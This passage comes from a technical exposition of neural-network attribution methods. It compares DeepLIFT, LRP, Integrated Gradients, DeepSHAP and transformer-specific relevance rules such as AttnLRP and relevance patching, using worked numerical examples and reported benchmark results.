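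m(x_i, t) = Σ_j m(x_i, h_j)·m(h_j, t)

One backward pass is therefore enough to compute the scores of all inputs.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers the weighted sum inside a neuron, z = Σ_i w_i·x_i + b. Each input contributes w_i·Δx_i, so its multiplier is w_i. The bias contributes nothing because it is the same in both runs of the network.

The Rescale rule covers the activation function a = f(z). This function has only one input, so the whole of Δa must come from Δz, and the multiplier is

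m = Δa / Δz

When Δz is close to zero, one can use the derivative instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

These two rules solve both of the problems above. In the saturated network with a reference of (0, 0), the sum inside the max falls from 1 to −1 and the max falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2 and each input gets a score of 0.5. For the unit with the threshold, a reference of 0 gives x a score of 0 when x is 9.9 and 0.1 when x is 10.1.

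In the running network at (2, 1), take (0, 0) as the reference. The sum inside h1 rises from 0 to 1, and so does h1, so its multiplier is 1. The sum inside h2 rises from −1 to 3, but h2 only rises from 0 to 3, so its multiplier is 3/4. The scores are

x1: 2·(2·1 + 1·3/4) = 5.5

x2: 1·(2·(−1) + 1·2·3/4) = −0.5

They add up to 5, because the output at the reference is 0.

Splitting LRP-0's bias share evenly gave the same scores. The negative score for x2 is misleading here too, because raising x2 from 0 to 1 does not lower the output, whether x1 is 0 or 2.

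### Rescale as an LRP rule

Ancona and colleagues write the Rescale rule in the form of LRP. The output neuron starts with a relevance of f(x) − f(x̄), and each layer passes its relevance down by

R_j = Σ_k ((a_j − ā_j)·w_jk / Σ_i (a_i − ā_i)·w_ik)·R_k

where ā_j is the reference activation of neuron j. This is LRP-0 with every activation replaced by its difference from the reference. The rule is local if each neuron may store its activations from both runs. Samek and Müller's claim that LRP can express DeepLIFT is therefore correct for the Rescale rule, as long as LRP may conserve a difference instead of the output.

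| Reference | Output at reference | Relevance of h1, h2 | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2, 3 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With the reference (1, 1), DeepLIFT gives x1 a score of 3, the full difference between the output of 5 and the reference output of 2. No feature gets credit for the reference output, so the scores can be read as shares of the output only if the reference output is close to zero.

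A bounded output also limits the scores. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives x1 + x2 and outputs 0.5 at the reference (0, 0). At (100, 0) the output is almost exactly 1 and x1 gets 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still about 1, so each input gets only 0.25, although x1 adds as much to the sum as before. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the value before the final sigmoid or softmax. For a softmax, they also subtract each input's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class, because adding the same amount to every softmax input does not change the probabilities.

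### When a zero reference gives LRP-0

Ancona and colleagues prove that Rescale with a zero reference equals LRP-0 if the network has no biases and every activation function is zero at zero. All reference activations are then zero, so the differences from the reference equal the activations. Without its bias, the example network outputs 6 at (2, 1), and both methods assign 6 to x1 and 0 to x2.

With the bias, LRP-0 gives 6, 0 and −1, while Rescale gives 5.5 and −0.5. Rescale subtracts half of the missing 1 from each input, because each contributes 2 to h2.

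A positive bias has a different effect. The neuron max(0, x1 + 2·x2 + 1) outputs 5 at (2, 1) and 1 at the origin. Both methods assign 2 to each input, but LRP-0 assigns the remaining 1 to the bias, while Rescale counts it as part of the reference output. At (−2, −1) the neuron outputs 0, so LRP-0 assigns nothing. Rescale assigns −0.5 to each input because together they lower the output from 1 to 0.

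The Rescale rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input for a ReLU network without biases and with a zero reference, but not in general. Nielsen and colleagues state the equivalence without these conditions.

### Reference and root point

DeepLIFT compares the actual input with a reference, much as DTD compares it with root points. DeepLIFT runs one reference through the whole network, while DTD chooses a separate root point for each neuron.

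For the z⁺-rule, the root is (1, 1) for h1 and (0.5, 0.25) for h2. Neither input produces the root that DTD uses one layer up, where both hidden units are zero. At (1, 1) the network gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 2, and at (0.5, 0.25) it gives h1 = 0.25 and h2 = 0. DTD does not require its roots to be consistent with each other, whereas DeepLIFT's reference activations always are, because they all come from the same run of the network.

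A root must also make the neuron's relevance zero, which a reference need not do. If a ReLU neuron is off at the reference, the straight line from the input to the reference crosses a root, and Rescale divides the neuron's relevance exactly as DTD does when it searches along that line. With the reference (0, 0), the line crosses the roots (0, 0) for h1 and (0.5, 0.25) for h2. The scores of 5.5 and −0.5 therefore match those from DTD's search straight towards the origin. With the reference (1, 1), h2 is still on, so no root lies between the input and the reference. DTD would distribute h2's full relevance of 3, but DeepLIFT distributes only the difference of 1 from the reference.

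In the running example, (1/3, 1/3) is a root of both hidden units, so it can serve as both the reference and every root. The two inputs then receive relevances of 5 and 0, and expanding the whole network at that point gives the same result. A large network usually has no such point, because the point would have to make many more neurons exactly zero than there are inputs to adjust.

The linear-region objection to DTD does not affect DeepLIFT's total. A multiplier uses the actual change in a neuron between two points, so it is exact even if the function has a kink between them, and summation-to-delta holds for any reference. But this guarantees only the sum, and individual scores can still mislead, as the −0.5 for x2 shows. Unlike the z⁺-rule, Rescale does not guarantee positivity.

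### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues identify another weakness of Rescale with the smaller of two non-negative inputs, which a ReLU network can compute as

min(x1, x2) = x1 − max(0, x1 − x2)

At (3, 1), with a zero reference, x1 gets 3 from the first term and −3 from the second, for a total of 0. x2 gets the whole output of 1, even though the output would be zero without x1.

The RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Let Δz⁺ be the sum of the positive terms w_i·Δx_i in a neuron and Δz⁻ the sum of the negative ones. The positive terms receive their average effect on the neuron, once without the negative terms and once with them:

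Δa⁺ = ½·[f(z̄ + Δz⁺) − f(z̄)] + ½·[f(z̄ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z̄ + Δz⁻)]

The formula for Δa⁻ swaps the + and − superscripts. The rule then divides each amount among the terms in its group, in proportion to their values. In the min example, Δz⁺ is 3 and Δz⁻ is −1, so Δa⁺ is 2.5 and Δa⁻ is −0.5. The scores are 0.5 for x1 (3 − 2.5) and 0.5 for x2.

In the running example with the reference (0, 0), x1 contributes Δz⁺ = 2 to h1 and x2 contributes Δz⁻ = −1. Their shares of h1's output are 1.5 and −0.5, which become 3 and −1 after multiplying by the output weight of 2. Both terms of h2 are positive and equal, so each input gets 1.5 from it. The totals are 4.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, which again add up to 5, and x2 no longer has a negative score.

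RevealCancel also removes a jump that Rescale can produce. Rescale can jump even at a neuron without a bias, although Shrikumar and colleagues say that differences from a reference avoid the discontinuities caused by biases. With a zero reference, the reference value of the sum inside h1 is at the kink, so Rescale gives h1 a multiplier of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off.

| Rule, reference (0, 0) | x1, x2 at (2, 1.99) | x1, x2 at (2, 2.01) |
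|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 5.67, −0.67 | 1.67, 3.35 |
| RevealCancel | 3.68, 1.32 | 3.67, 1.35 |

A different reference would also help. With (1, 0), where h1 is on, Rescale's multiplier for h1 would change only from 1 to 0.99.

RevealCancel fits the LRP formula less well than Rescale does. At the input (1, 1), h1 is zero, as at the reference, so it has no relevance and an LRP rule would pass nothing on, whereas RevealCancel passes 1 to x1 and −1 to x2. These still sum to zero, but the rule must propagate two amounts for each neuron instead of one.

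Passing on such amounts is not always desirable. If a neuron that detects a pattern stays off, its inputs may be just noise, and Rescale rightly assigns them no contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale in such cases.

Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* that RevealCancel still underestimates the effects of inputs that cancel each other. Their example is a neuron max(0, 0.9·x1 − x2), where x1 is chest pain and x2 is pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. At (1, 1) the neuron outputs zero, and Rescale gives both inputs zero. RevealCancel gives them 0.45 and −0.45, but without x2 the neuron would output 0.9. RevealCancel averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, so its scores are too low only as measures of the full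 effect of removing x2. The problem with Rescale seems to be common, since Dejl and colleagues find that on average 49 percent of neurons in fully connected networks are involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect.

### Average slopes and Integrated Gradients

Ancona and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that Rescale is also a modified gradient, multiplied by x − x̄ instead of x. It replaces the slope of each activation function with

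g = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

The proof only needs to compare the multipliers for each operation, because both methods combine them by the same chain rule. DeepLIFT's multiplier for a weighted sum is the weight, as in the ordinary gradient. Its multiplier for an activation function is g, the average slope of the function between z̄ and z. In the running network with a zero reference, g is 1 for h1 and 3/4 for h2.

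Ancona and colleagues leave the gradient of max-pooling unchanged, as the public DeepLIFT code did. This can break summation-to-delta. For example, if two activations change from (0, 1) to (2, 1), their maximum rises by 1, but using the gradient at the input gives the first activation a contribution of 2. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to handle max operations.

Integrated Gradients takes the average over the whole network instead of each neuron. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It follows the straight line from the reference to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

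IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i)·∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x̄ + α·(x − x̄)) dα

These scores also add up to f(x) − f(x̄). In the running network, h1 is on along the whole line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and h2 is on for the last three quarters, so Integrated Gradients gives 5.5 and −0.5, the same scores as Rescale. The two methods always agree if the network has one hidden layer and a linear output, because the sum inside each hidden unit changes at a constant rate along the line, which makes the unit's average slope over the line equal to its Rescale multiplier.

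Adding another layer can make Rescale and Integrated Gradients give different scores. With the output max(0, 2·h1 + h2 − 4) from the discussion of DTD, the output unit is off for the first five sixths of the line. For the last sixth, the gradient is (3, 0), so Integrated Gradients gives 2·3/6 = 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. Rescale multiplies its previous scores by the output unit's average slope, 1/5, and gets 1.1 and −0.1. Rescale uses 3/4 as the slope of h2, although h2 is on throughout the part of the line where it can affect the output. Average slopes do not always obey the chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues object that, for this reason, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

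Integrated Gradients does not solve the min problem. At (1, 3) with a zero reference, it attributes the whole output to x1, while Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all orders of adding the inputs, attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They argue for their method by presenting a proof that it is the only one of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and gives other sets of axioms that do single out the method.

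Ancona and colleagues compared the methods using a test called Sensitivity-n. They set n randomly chosen features to zero and checked whether those features' scores summed to the change in the output. In the running network, removing x1 lowers the output by 4, removing x2 changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 5. No pair of scores can match all three changes, and they prove that none of the methods passes for every n unless the model behaves linearly. They therefore measured the correlation between the summed scores and the output changes, using 100 random subsets for each n and averaging over 1,000 samples per dataset.

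They tested the methods on MNIST digits, two other image datasets and film reviews. Rescale and Integrated Gradients agreed closely on most tasks, so they recommend Rescale as a faster approximation. Rescale needs one backward pass, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for Integrated Gradients. The two methods differed on an LSTM, which multiplies activations together. Removing one feature at a time best predicted the effect of removing small sets of features, while Rescale and Integrated Gradients were better suited to larger sets. These results show how closely the two methods agree, but the removal test sets features to zero, which suits methods with a zero reference.

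### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already described DeepLIFT's scores as the Shapley values of a linearized network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) make the connection exact for individual neurons in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule computes the exact Shapley value for an activation function, which has only one input, and then divides it linearly among the neuron's inputs. Its RevealCancel rule computes exact Shapley values for two groups of inputs, the positive and the negative.

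In the running network, RevealCancel's scores of 4.5 and 0.5 are the exact Shapley values. This is partly a coincidence, because the two inputs contribute equally to h2. At (3, 1), RevealCancel gives 7.4 and 0.6, while the Shapley values are 7.5 and 0.5.

DeepSHAP also replaces the single reference with a set of background samples. It computes DeepLIFT scores for each sample and averages them, so the averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the mean output over the background, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out. The original version in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) averaged the samples first and used that average as the single reference. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging the scores is correct if one wants Shapley values for the background distribution.

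Even in a small network, averaging the Rescale scores over the references can give a different result from averaging the references first. With (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the references, averaging the scores gives 4.25 and −0.25. Their sum is 4, which is 5 minus the mean reference output of 1. Averaging the references first gives (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.5, and the scores become 4.5 and 0.

DeepLIFT can also miss features when it uses a single reference. Every DeepLIFT score contains the factor Δx_i, so an input of zero always scores zero if the reference is all zeros. Chen and colleagues showed this effect on CIFAR-10 photographs, where DeepLIFT gave low scores to dark regions. When they used 1,000 random training images as references, the dark regions also received scores. They showed only a few images, but the effect follows from the formula.

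In another example, a model predicted that a 67-year-old man had a high risk of dying within 15 years. His age and sex were the main reasons for the prediction when he was compared with the general population, but they mattered little when he was compared with other men over 60. Both explanations can be correct because each explains his risk relative to a different group.

### The MNIST and genomics experiments

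Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a convolutional MNIST network with 99.2 percent accuracy, using an all-zero reference. They tried to turn one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. They ranked the pixels by their score for the original digit minus their score for the target digit, and erased up to 157 of them, 20 percent of the image. They then measured how far the network's output shifted towards the target, using 1,000 test images for each original digit.

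RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other backpropagation methods, and replacing it with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well as Gradient × Input, and using 10 steps instead of 5 made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation and thresholds are not common problems on MNIST. The experiment therefore supports treating positive and negative contributions separately, but offers little support for the original reason for using a reference.

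Erasing a pixel sets it to its reference value, which could favour methods that use this reference. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves this effect for a linear model. The best methods include Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients if the test replaces pixels with zero, but are the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it if the test uses uniform noise. But this effect does not explain RevealCancel's lead over Integrated Gradients on MNIST, because both used the all-zero reference.

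The genomics experiment used simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters, so the researchers knew where the relevant patterns were. They inserted up to three copies of the patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. The sequences were divided equally into those with both patterns, only GATA1's, only TAL1's, and neither. One network learned to detect GATA1's pattern, TAL1's pattern, and the presence of both. The reference gave each letter its background frequency, 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G.

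For the third task, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less even though both patterns were present, but RevealCancel never did. This is the min problem again, because the network's output depends on both patterns and the weaker one limits it. Gradient × Input also had the threshold problem: its scores jumped once a pattern was strong enough and barely rose after that.

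RevealCancel was noisy when used in every layer, and worked better when the two convolutional layers used Rescale instead. On MNIST, however, Rescale made the results worse. DeepLIFT users, like LRP users, therefore have to choose a rule for each layer.

### Choosing the reference

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against, and to consider using several references. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the reference as part of every additive attribution method, whether or not the user states it.

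*Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of methods for genetics, says that the choice of reference can strongly affect the accuracy of the scores but that the field has no agreed guideline. Many researchers make references by shuffling the DNA sequence while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) uses 10 such references per sequence, *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses 20, and *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* uses 100. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* instead uses a single all-zero input, which represents a sequence of unknown letters.

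*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) found the usual references limited for microscope slides of tissue. The model's input is a set of learned feature vectors, so an all-zero vector may have an unintended meaning or resemble nothing in the data. The dataset mean tends to favour the most common class. The paper instead compares slides that contain a tumour with patches from slides that do not, and reports clearer heatmaps. This reference suits the question of why the model detected a tumour, but clearer heatmaps are not necessarily more accurate.

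*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a reference that looks like real data and lies on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided between classes. This reference resembles DTD's root point but is chosen for the whole network. In tests of Integrated Gradients on synthetic data, such references gave only positive scores, while others gave both positive and negative scores. But a reference on the boundary does not guarantee positive scores. In the running example, (0, 0) lies on the edge of the region where the output is zero, and Integrated Gradients with this reference gives x2 a score of −0.5.

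*FRInGe* (2026) surveys other methods, which reduce the dependence on any single reference by averaging over several, constructing a set of them or weighting the candidates. With averaging, the user still has to choose the population to average over, as with the 67-year-old man. The paper's own method defines the reference by the model's predicted probabilities instead of by input values.

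## Attention, normalization and products

On a ReLU network without biases, which is positively homogeneous of degree one, LRP-0, Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT with a zero reference agree and conserve relevance. Transformers also multiply and divide activations by one another, and neither operation has degree one.

A transformer represents each token, such as a word or an image patch, by a vector. In an attention head, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are linear functions of its vector. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

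A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d),  O = A·V

where d is the length of a key. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε under the square root to avoid division by zero. Many transformers also have gates, which multiply one activation by another.

### Products and normalization under Gradient × Input

When two activations are multiplied, as in 2 × 3 = 6, the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so Gradient × Input gives both a score of 6. The scores sum to 12, twice the output, because the product is homogeneous of degree two (Euler's theorem). Each score correctly measures how much the output would fall if that factor alone were set to zero, but the two scores cannot both be shares of the same output of 6.

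Normalization has degree zero, because scaling a vector before dividing it by its size does not change the result. The Gradient × Input scores for each output entry therefore sum to zero. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives a first entry of 0.6, for which the 3 receives a score of 0.384 and the 4 receives −0.384.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what happens in both parts of a real transformer. In layer normalization, the fraction of the relevance that survives is

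ε / (ε + variance)

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, this is about one millionth. For an attention head with outputs y_j, the scores of everything that enters the head sum to

Σ_j R(y_j) + 2·Σ_j Cov_j(q, x)·∂f/∂y_j

The covariance is between the logits q and the token vectors x, with the attention weights as probabilities. Conservation fails whenever the second term is nonzero. Ali and colleagues expect this to be common because the logits depend on the tokens.

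Suppose an attention head has one query and two tokens, with logits 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0. The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and if the values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Gradient × Input assigns 3 and 2 to the values, which already add up to the output. But it also assigns −0.82 to the first logit, because raising that logit moves attention towards the smaller value. The logit is a product of a query and a key, so each of them receives the full −0.82, and the total is 3.35 instead of 5.

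### DeepLIFT on a product

DeepLIFT's summation-to-delta fails on products too. Ancona and colleagues restrict their modified-gradient framework to networks without multiplicative units, and give a counterexample:

h(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 − 1)·max(0, x2)

At (3, 2) the output is 2·2 = 4, and at the reference (0, 0) it is 0. The Rescale multipliers of the two ReLUs are 2/3 and 1. If we use the ordinary gradient for the product, as Ancona and colleagues do, x1 receives 3·(2/3)·2 = 4 and x2 receives 2·1·2 = 4. These scores sum to 8, but they should sum to 4, the difference in output. Integrated Gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33, which sum to 4.

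The gates of an LSTM contain such products, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT did not produce meaningful scores there.

### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues correct Gradient × Input by changing two derivatives. In the backward pass, they treat the attention weights as constants, so each head becomes a linear layer from values to outputs, and LRP-0 applies to it. They also treat the denominator in layer normalization as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, which is also linear. With these changes, both operations conserve relevance by construction.

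In the small attention head, the values receive 3 and 2, and the query and keys receive nothing. In the normalization example, the first entry, 3, receives all of the 0.6 and the second entry, 4, receives 0, even though increasing the second entry would lower the result.

The method is easy to program because it is Gradient × Input with the attention weights and the denominators treated as constants. This also saves a little time. On short film reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 for ordinary Gradient × Input.

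Ali and colleagues checked conservation by plotting the sum of the scores against the output for two models, one for classifying film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With the repairs, the points lay near the diagonal, and the researchers attribute the remaining deviations to biases. The sums from Gradient × Input were far from the output, and for the digits they tended to fall as the output rose.

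*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations following Ali and colleagues used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. The feedforward blocks, which often use GELU units, were left with the ordinary gradient. At an input of 1, a GELU unit outputs 0.84 but has a slope of 1.08, so multiplying the gradient by the input creates relevance. The usual remedy is the identity rule, which passes a unit's relevance unchanged through its activation function.

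### AttnLRP's rules

Under Ali and colleagues' rule, queries and keys never receive relevance, so the scores cannot show why a head attended to one token and not another. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object to this and derive rules for every part of the head from DTD. They expand each operation around a reference point x̃ and collect everything that does not multiply an input into a constant term:

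f_j(x) = Σ_i J_ji·x_i + b̃_j

where J_ji is the slope at x̃. The constant b̃_j can keep its share of the relevance, like a bias, or pass it on to the inputs.

For the softmax they expand at the actual logits and let the constant keep its share. With logits z_i, weights s_i and incoming relevances R_i, the rule is

R(z_i) = z_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j)

They argue that a softmax over N logits has a kind of built-in bias, since it outputs 1/N for each logit even when all the logits are zero.

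For a product of N factors, Achtibat and colleagues also expand at the actual input, but they distribute the constant term evenly or leave it out. Each factor then receives 1/N of the relevance. In the matrix product A·V, this means dividing each output's relevance among the terms A_ji·V_ip in proportion to their size, then splitting each term's share in half between the attention weight and the value. They prove that applying LRP-ε to both factors without this halving would double the relevance, and note that two earlier adaptations of LRP to attention had this problem.

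For normalization, a Taylor expansion at zero, with the constant term folded into the input, gives the identity rule for the division. Ali and colleagues had in effect used the same rule.

| Operation | Rule of Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP rule | AttnLRP's expansion point | Does AttnLRP conserve relevance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no relevance passes | formula above | actual logits | only if the constant term counts |
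| Attention weights times values | all to the values | half to each | actual input | yes |
| Division in normalization | denominator is constant | identity | zero | yes |
| Activation function | ordinary gradient | identity | not needed | yes |
| Linear layer | LRP-0 | LRP-ε | any point | apart from ε, if biases count |

In the small attention head, AttnLRP assigns relevances of 1.5 and 1 to the two values, half of what they received before. The attention weights also receive 1.5 and 1. The softmax rule turns these into 1.10·(1.5 − 0.75·2.5) = −0.41 for the first logit and 0 for the second. The values and logits together receive 2.09, and the constant term receives the other 2.91. AttnLRP can therefore lose more than half of a head's relevance unless we count the constant term, which belongs to no token.

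### What selects the rules

Achtibat and colleagues derive all these rules within DTD, but the Taylor expansion determines only the softmax rule. Expanding a function at the actual input and assigning the constant term its share of the relevance is equivalent to Gradient × Input, as they note. A softmax output is never zero, so there is no root to expand at. This leaves only a first-order approximation at the input, which DTD was originally meant to improve on.

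The slope does not affect the normalization rule. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is 1,000, so the first-order term for an entry of 1 is 1,000, while the actual output is about 1. The constant term makes up the difference of about −999. This is an extreme case of the linear-region objection, but when the constant term is also assigned to the input, the two terms sum to the output and the input receives all the relevance. The rule uses the expansion only to establish that, at zero, the other entries of the vector do not influence this one, so no relevance passes between them.

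For products, DTD's original criteria lead to a different rule. At the actual input, the first-order terms of 2 × 3 are 6 and 6, and the constant is −6. Sharing the −6 equally gives 3 and 3, but Taylor's theorem does not require equal sharing. We can avoid the constant by expanding at a root such as (2, 0), where the slopes are 0 and 2. The terms are then 0 and 2·3 = 6, and the expansion is exact. The matching root for an attention head keeps the actual attention weights and sets the values to zero. Expanding there assigns all the relevance to the values, which is the rule Ali and colleagues use. We cannot instead choose a root with all attention weights at zero, because a softmax cannot produce such weights.

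Symmetry is the better argument for the equal split. Achtibat and colleagues show that the equal split also follows from Shapley values with a baseline of zero, since setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero.

Conservation does not determine which rule to use either. A product's relevance of 6 can be split between its two factors as 6 and 0, 0 and 6, or 3 and 3, and every split conserves it. For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues rejected two strictly conserving rules. One shares the constant equally among the logits, and the other passes each weight's relevance straight to its logit. Both can assign relevance to a logit of zero, and the next rule down then divides by that zero. In an explanation of the language model Llama 2's answer about Mount Everest, these rules produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

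So Taylor expansions supply candidate formulas and conservation excludes some of them. Symmetry, numerical stability and performance in tests decide among the rest.

### Faithfulness tests

Ali and colleagues tested their rules by starting from an empty text and adding words back, most relevant first. With a good explanation, the model's probability for the correct class rises quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. On short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the area was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for Gradient × Input and 0.908 with both repairs. The repaired method scored best on all nine datasets, which also included tweets, dialogues, molecules and digits. It also scored best on all nine in a second test, which removed the least relevant inputs first and measured how much the output changed.

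Most of the gain came from the normalization rule. On SST-2, that rule alone reached 0.907, while the attention rule alone, which treats attention weights as constant, reached 0.855. On IMDB, a dataset of longer film reviews, the attention rule alone was slightly worse than Gradient × Input, at 0.911 against 0.920.

Achtibat and colleagues removed inputs from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, then measured the area between the two curves. They did this for the image transformer ViT-B-16 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For two other language models, they used questions about a passage and checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. CP-LRP in the table is Ali and colleagues' method, as named in later papers. Higher numbers are better.

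| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

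AttnLRP has the highest score in every column, but its new attention rules are only part of the reason. On the image transformer, nearly all of the improvement came from using LRP-γ in the linear layers, which helped CP-LRP almost as much. If speed matters, Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in such models, as Ali and colleagues do.

An ablation on the language models measured the effect of AttnLRP's rules in different parts of the network. On Wikipedia text, using the rules only in the attention heads of Llama 2 raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and using them in the gates as well raised it to 10.93. On Mixtral, which sends each token to a few specialized subnetworks, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, to 0.78 with the gates and to 0.96 with the routing layers. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gates or routing, so Achtibat and colleagues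 had to extend CP-LRP to these layers, and part of AttnLRP's lead is over that extension.

The question-answering test also assumes that the model used only the words of the answer. This is reasonable for seeing a trend, as Achtibat and colleagues say, but a model may well have used the surrounding sentence too.

### The order of multiplication

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that, under the equal split, the scores depend on how a product is grouped in the program, even though the function is the same. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two factors receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 instead. AttnLRP's own rule for a product of three factors would give 8 to each.

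They confirmed this with two small networks whose attention had no softmax, so the matrix products could be computed in any order. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function of MNIST digits, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. The result does not apply directly to ordinary attention, where the softmax fixes the order.

The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to both logits in the small head leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but changes the logits' scores from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38. Adding the same vector to every key in a transformer can produce such a shift. Ali and colleagues' rule avoids the problem because it gives logits no relevance.

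This matters for software that applies LRP to whatever operations a program contains. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes such a system. It follows the computation graph recorded for ordinary gradients, so it doesn't need a separate version for each architecture. If it splits products equally, the recorded order of multiplication will affect the scores.

You et al. also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which removes each token in turn and records the change in the output. On BERT, an older language model, the correlation with leave-one-out on SST was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

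Leave-one-out is a debatable standard for a conserving method. In the product of three numbers, it gives 24 to each factor, a total of 72, so no division of the output can match it. You and colleagues use correlations, which ignore overall scale, but leave-one-out still measures each input's effect, whereas a conserving method assigns each input a share of the output. When they removed many tokens in order and measured the gap between the two removal orders, AttnLRP did better on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and CP-LRP did better on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). Achtibat and colleagues had found AttnLRP clearly ahead on IMDB with Llama 2, so the ranking seems to depend on the model or the details of the test.

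### Relevance patching

The same backward pass assigns a relevance score to every internal neuron, and researchers increasingly use LRP to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. Achtibat and colleagues looked for the neurons behind the small language model Phi-1.5's completion "Arctic" after a prompt about where ice bears live, and found one that responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This is a single chosen example, but the intervention is evidence that the neurons do what their scores suggested.

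Activation patching makes such interventions systematic. One runs the model on an original prompt and on an altered one, copies a component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. Testing every component this way is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this formula but replace the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ, which is a component's relevance divided by its activation:

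estimated effect = (patched activation − original activation)·ρ

Relevance patching treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants, as Ali and colleagues do, passes relevance unchanged through activation functions, and halves it at gates. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must identify who received an object. They compared the estimates with the true effects of patching in eight models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Qwen2 with 7 billion. For the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were also large in the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output, but smaller for attention layer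 outputs.

A second experiment used relevance patching to search Pythia-70M for the features that make a verb agree with its subject. The sets of features it found accounted for about as much of the model's behaviour as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps.

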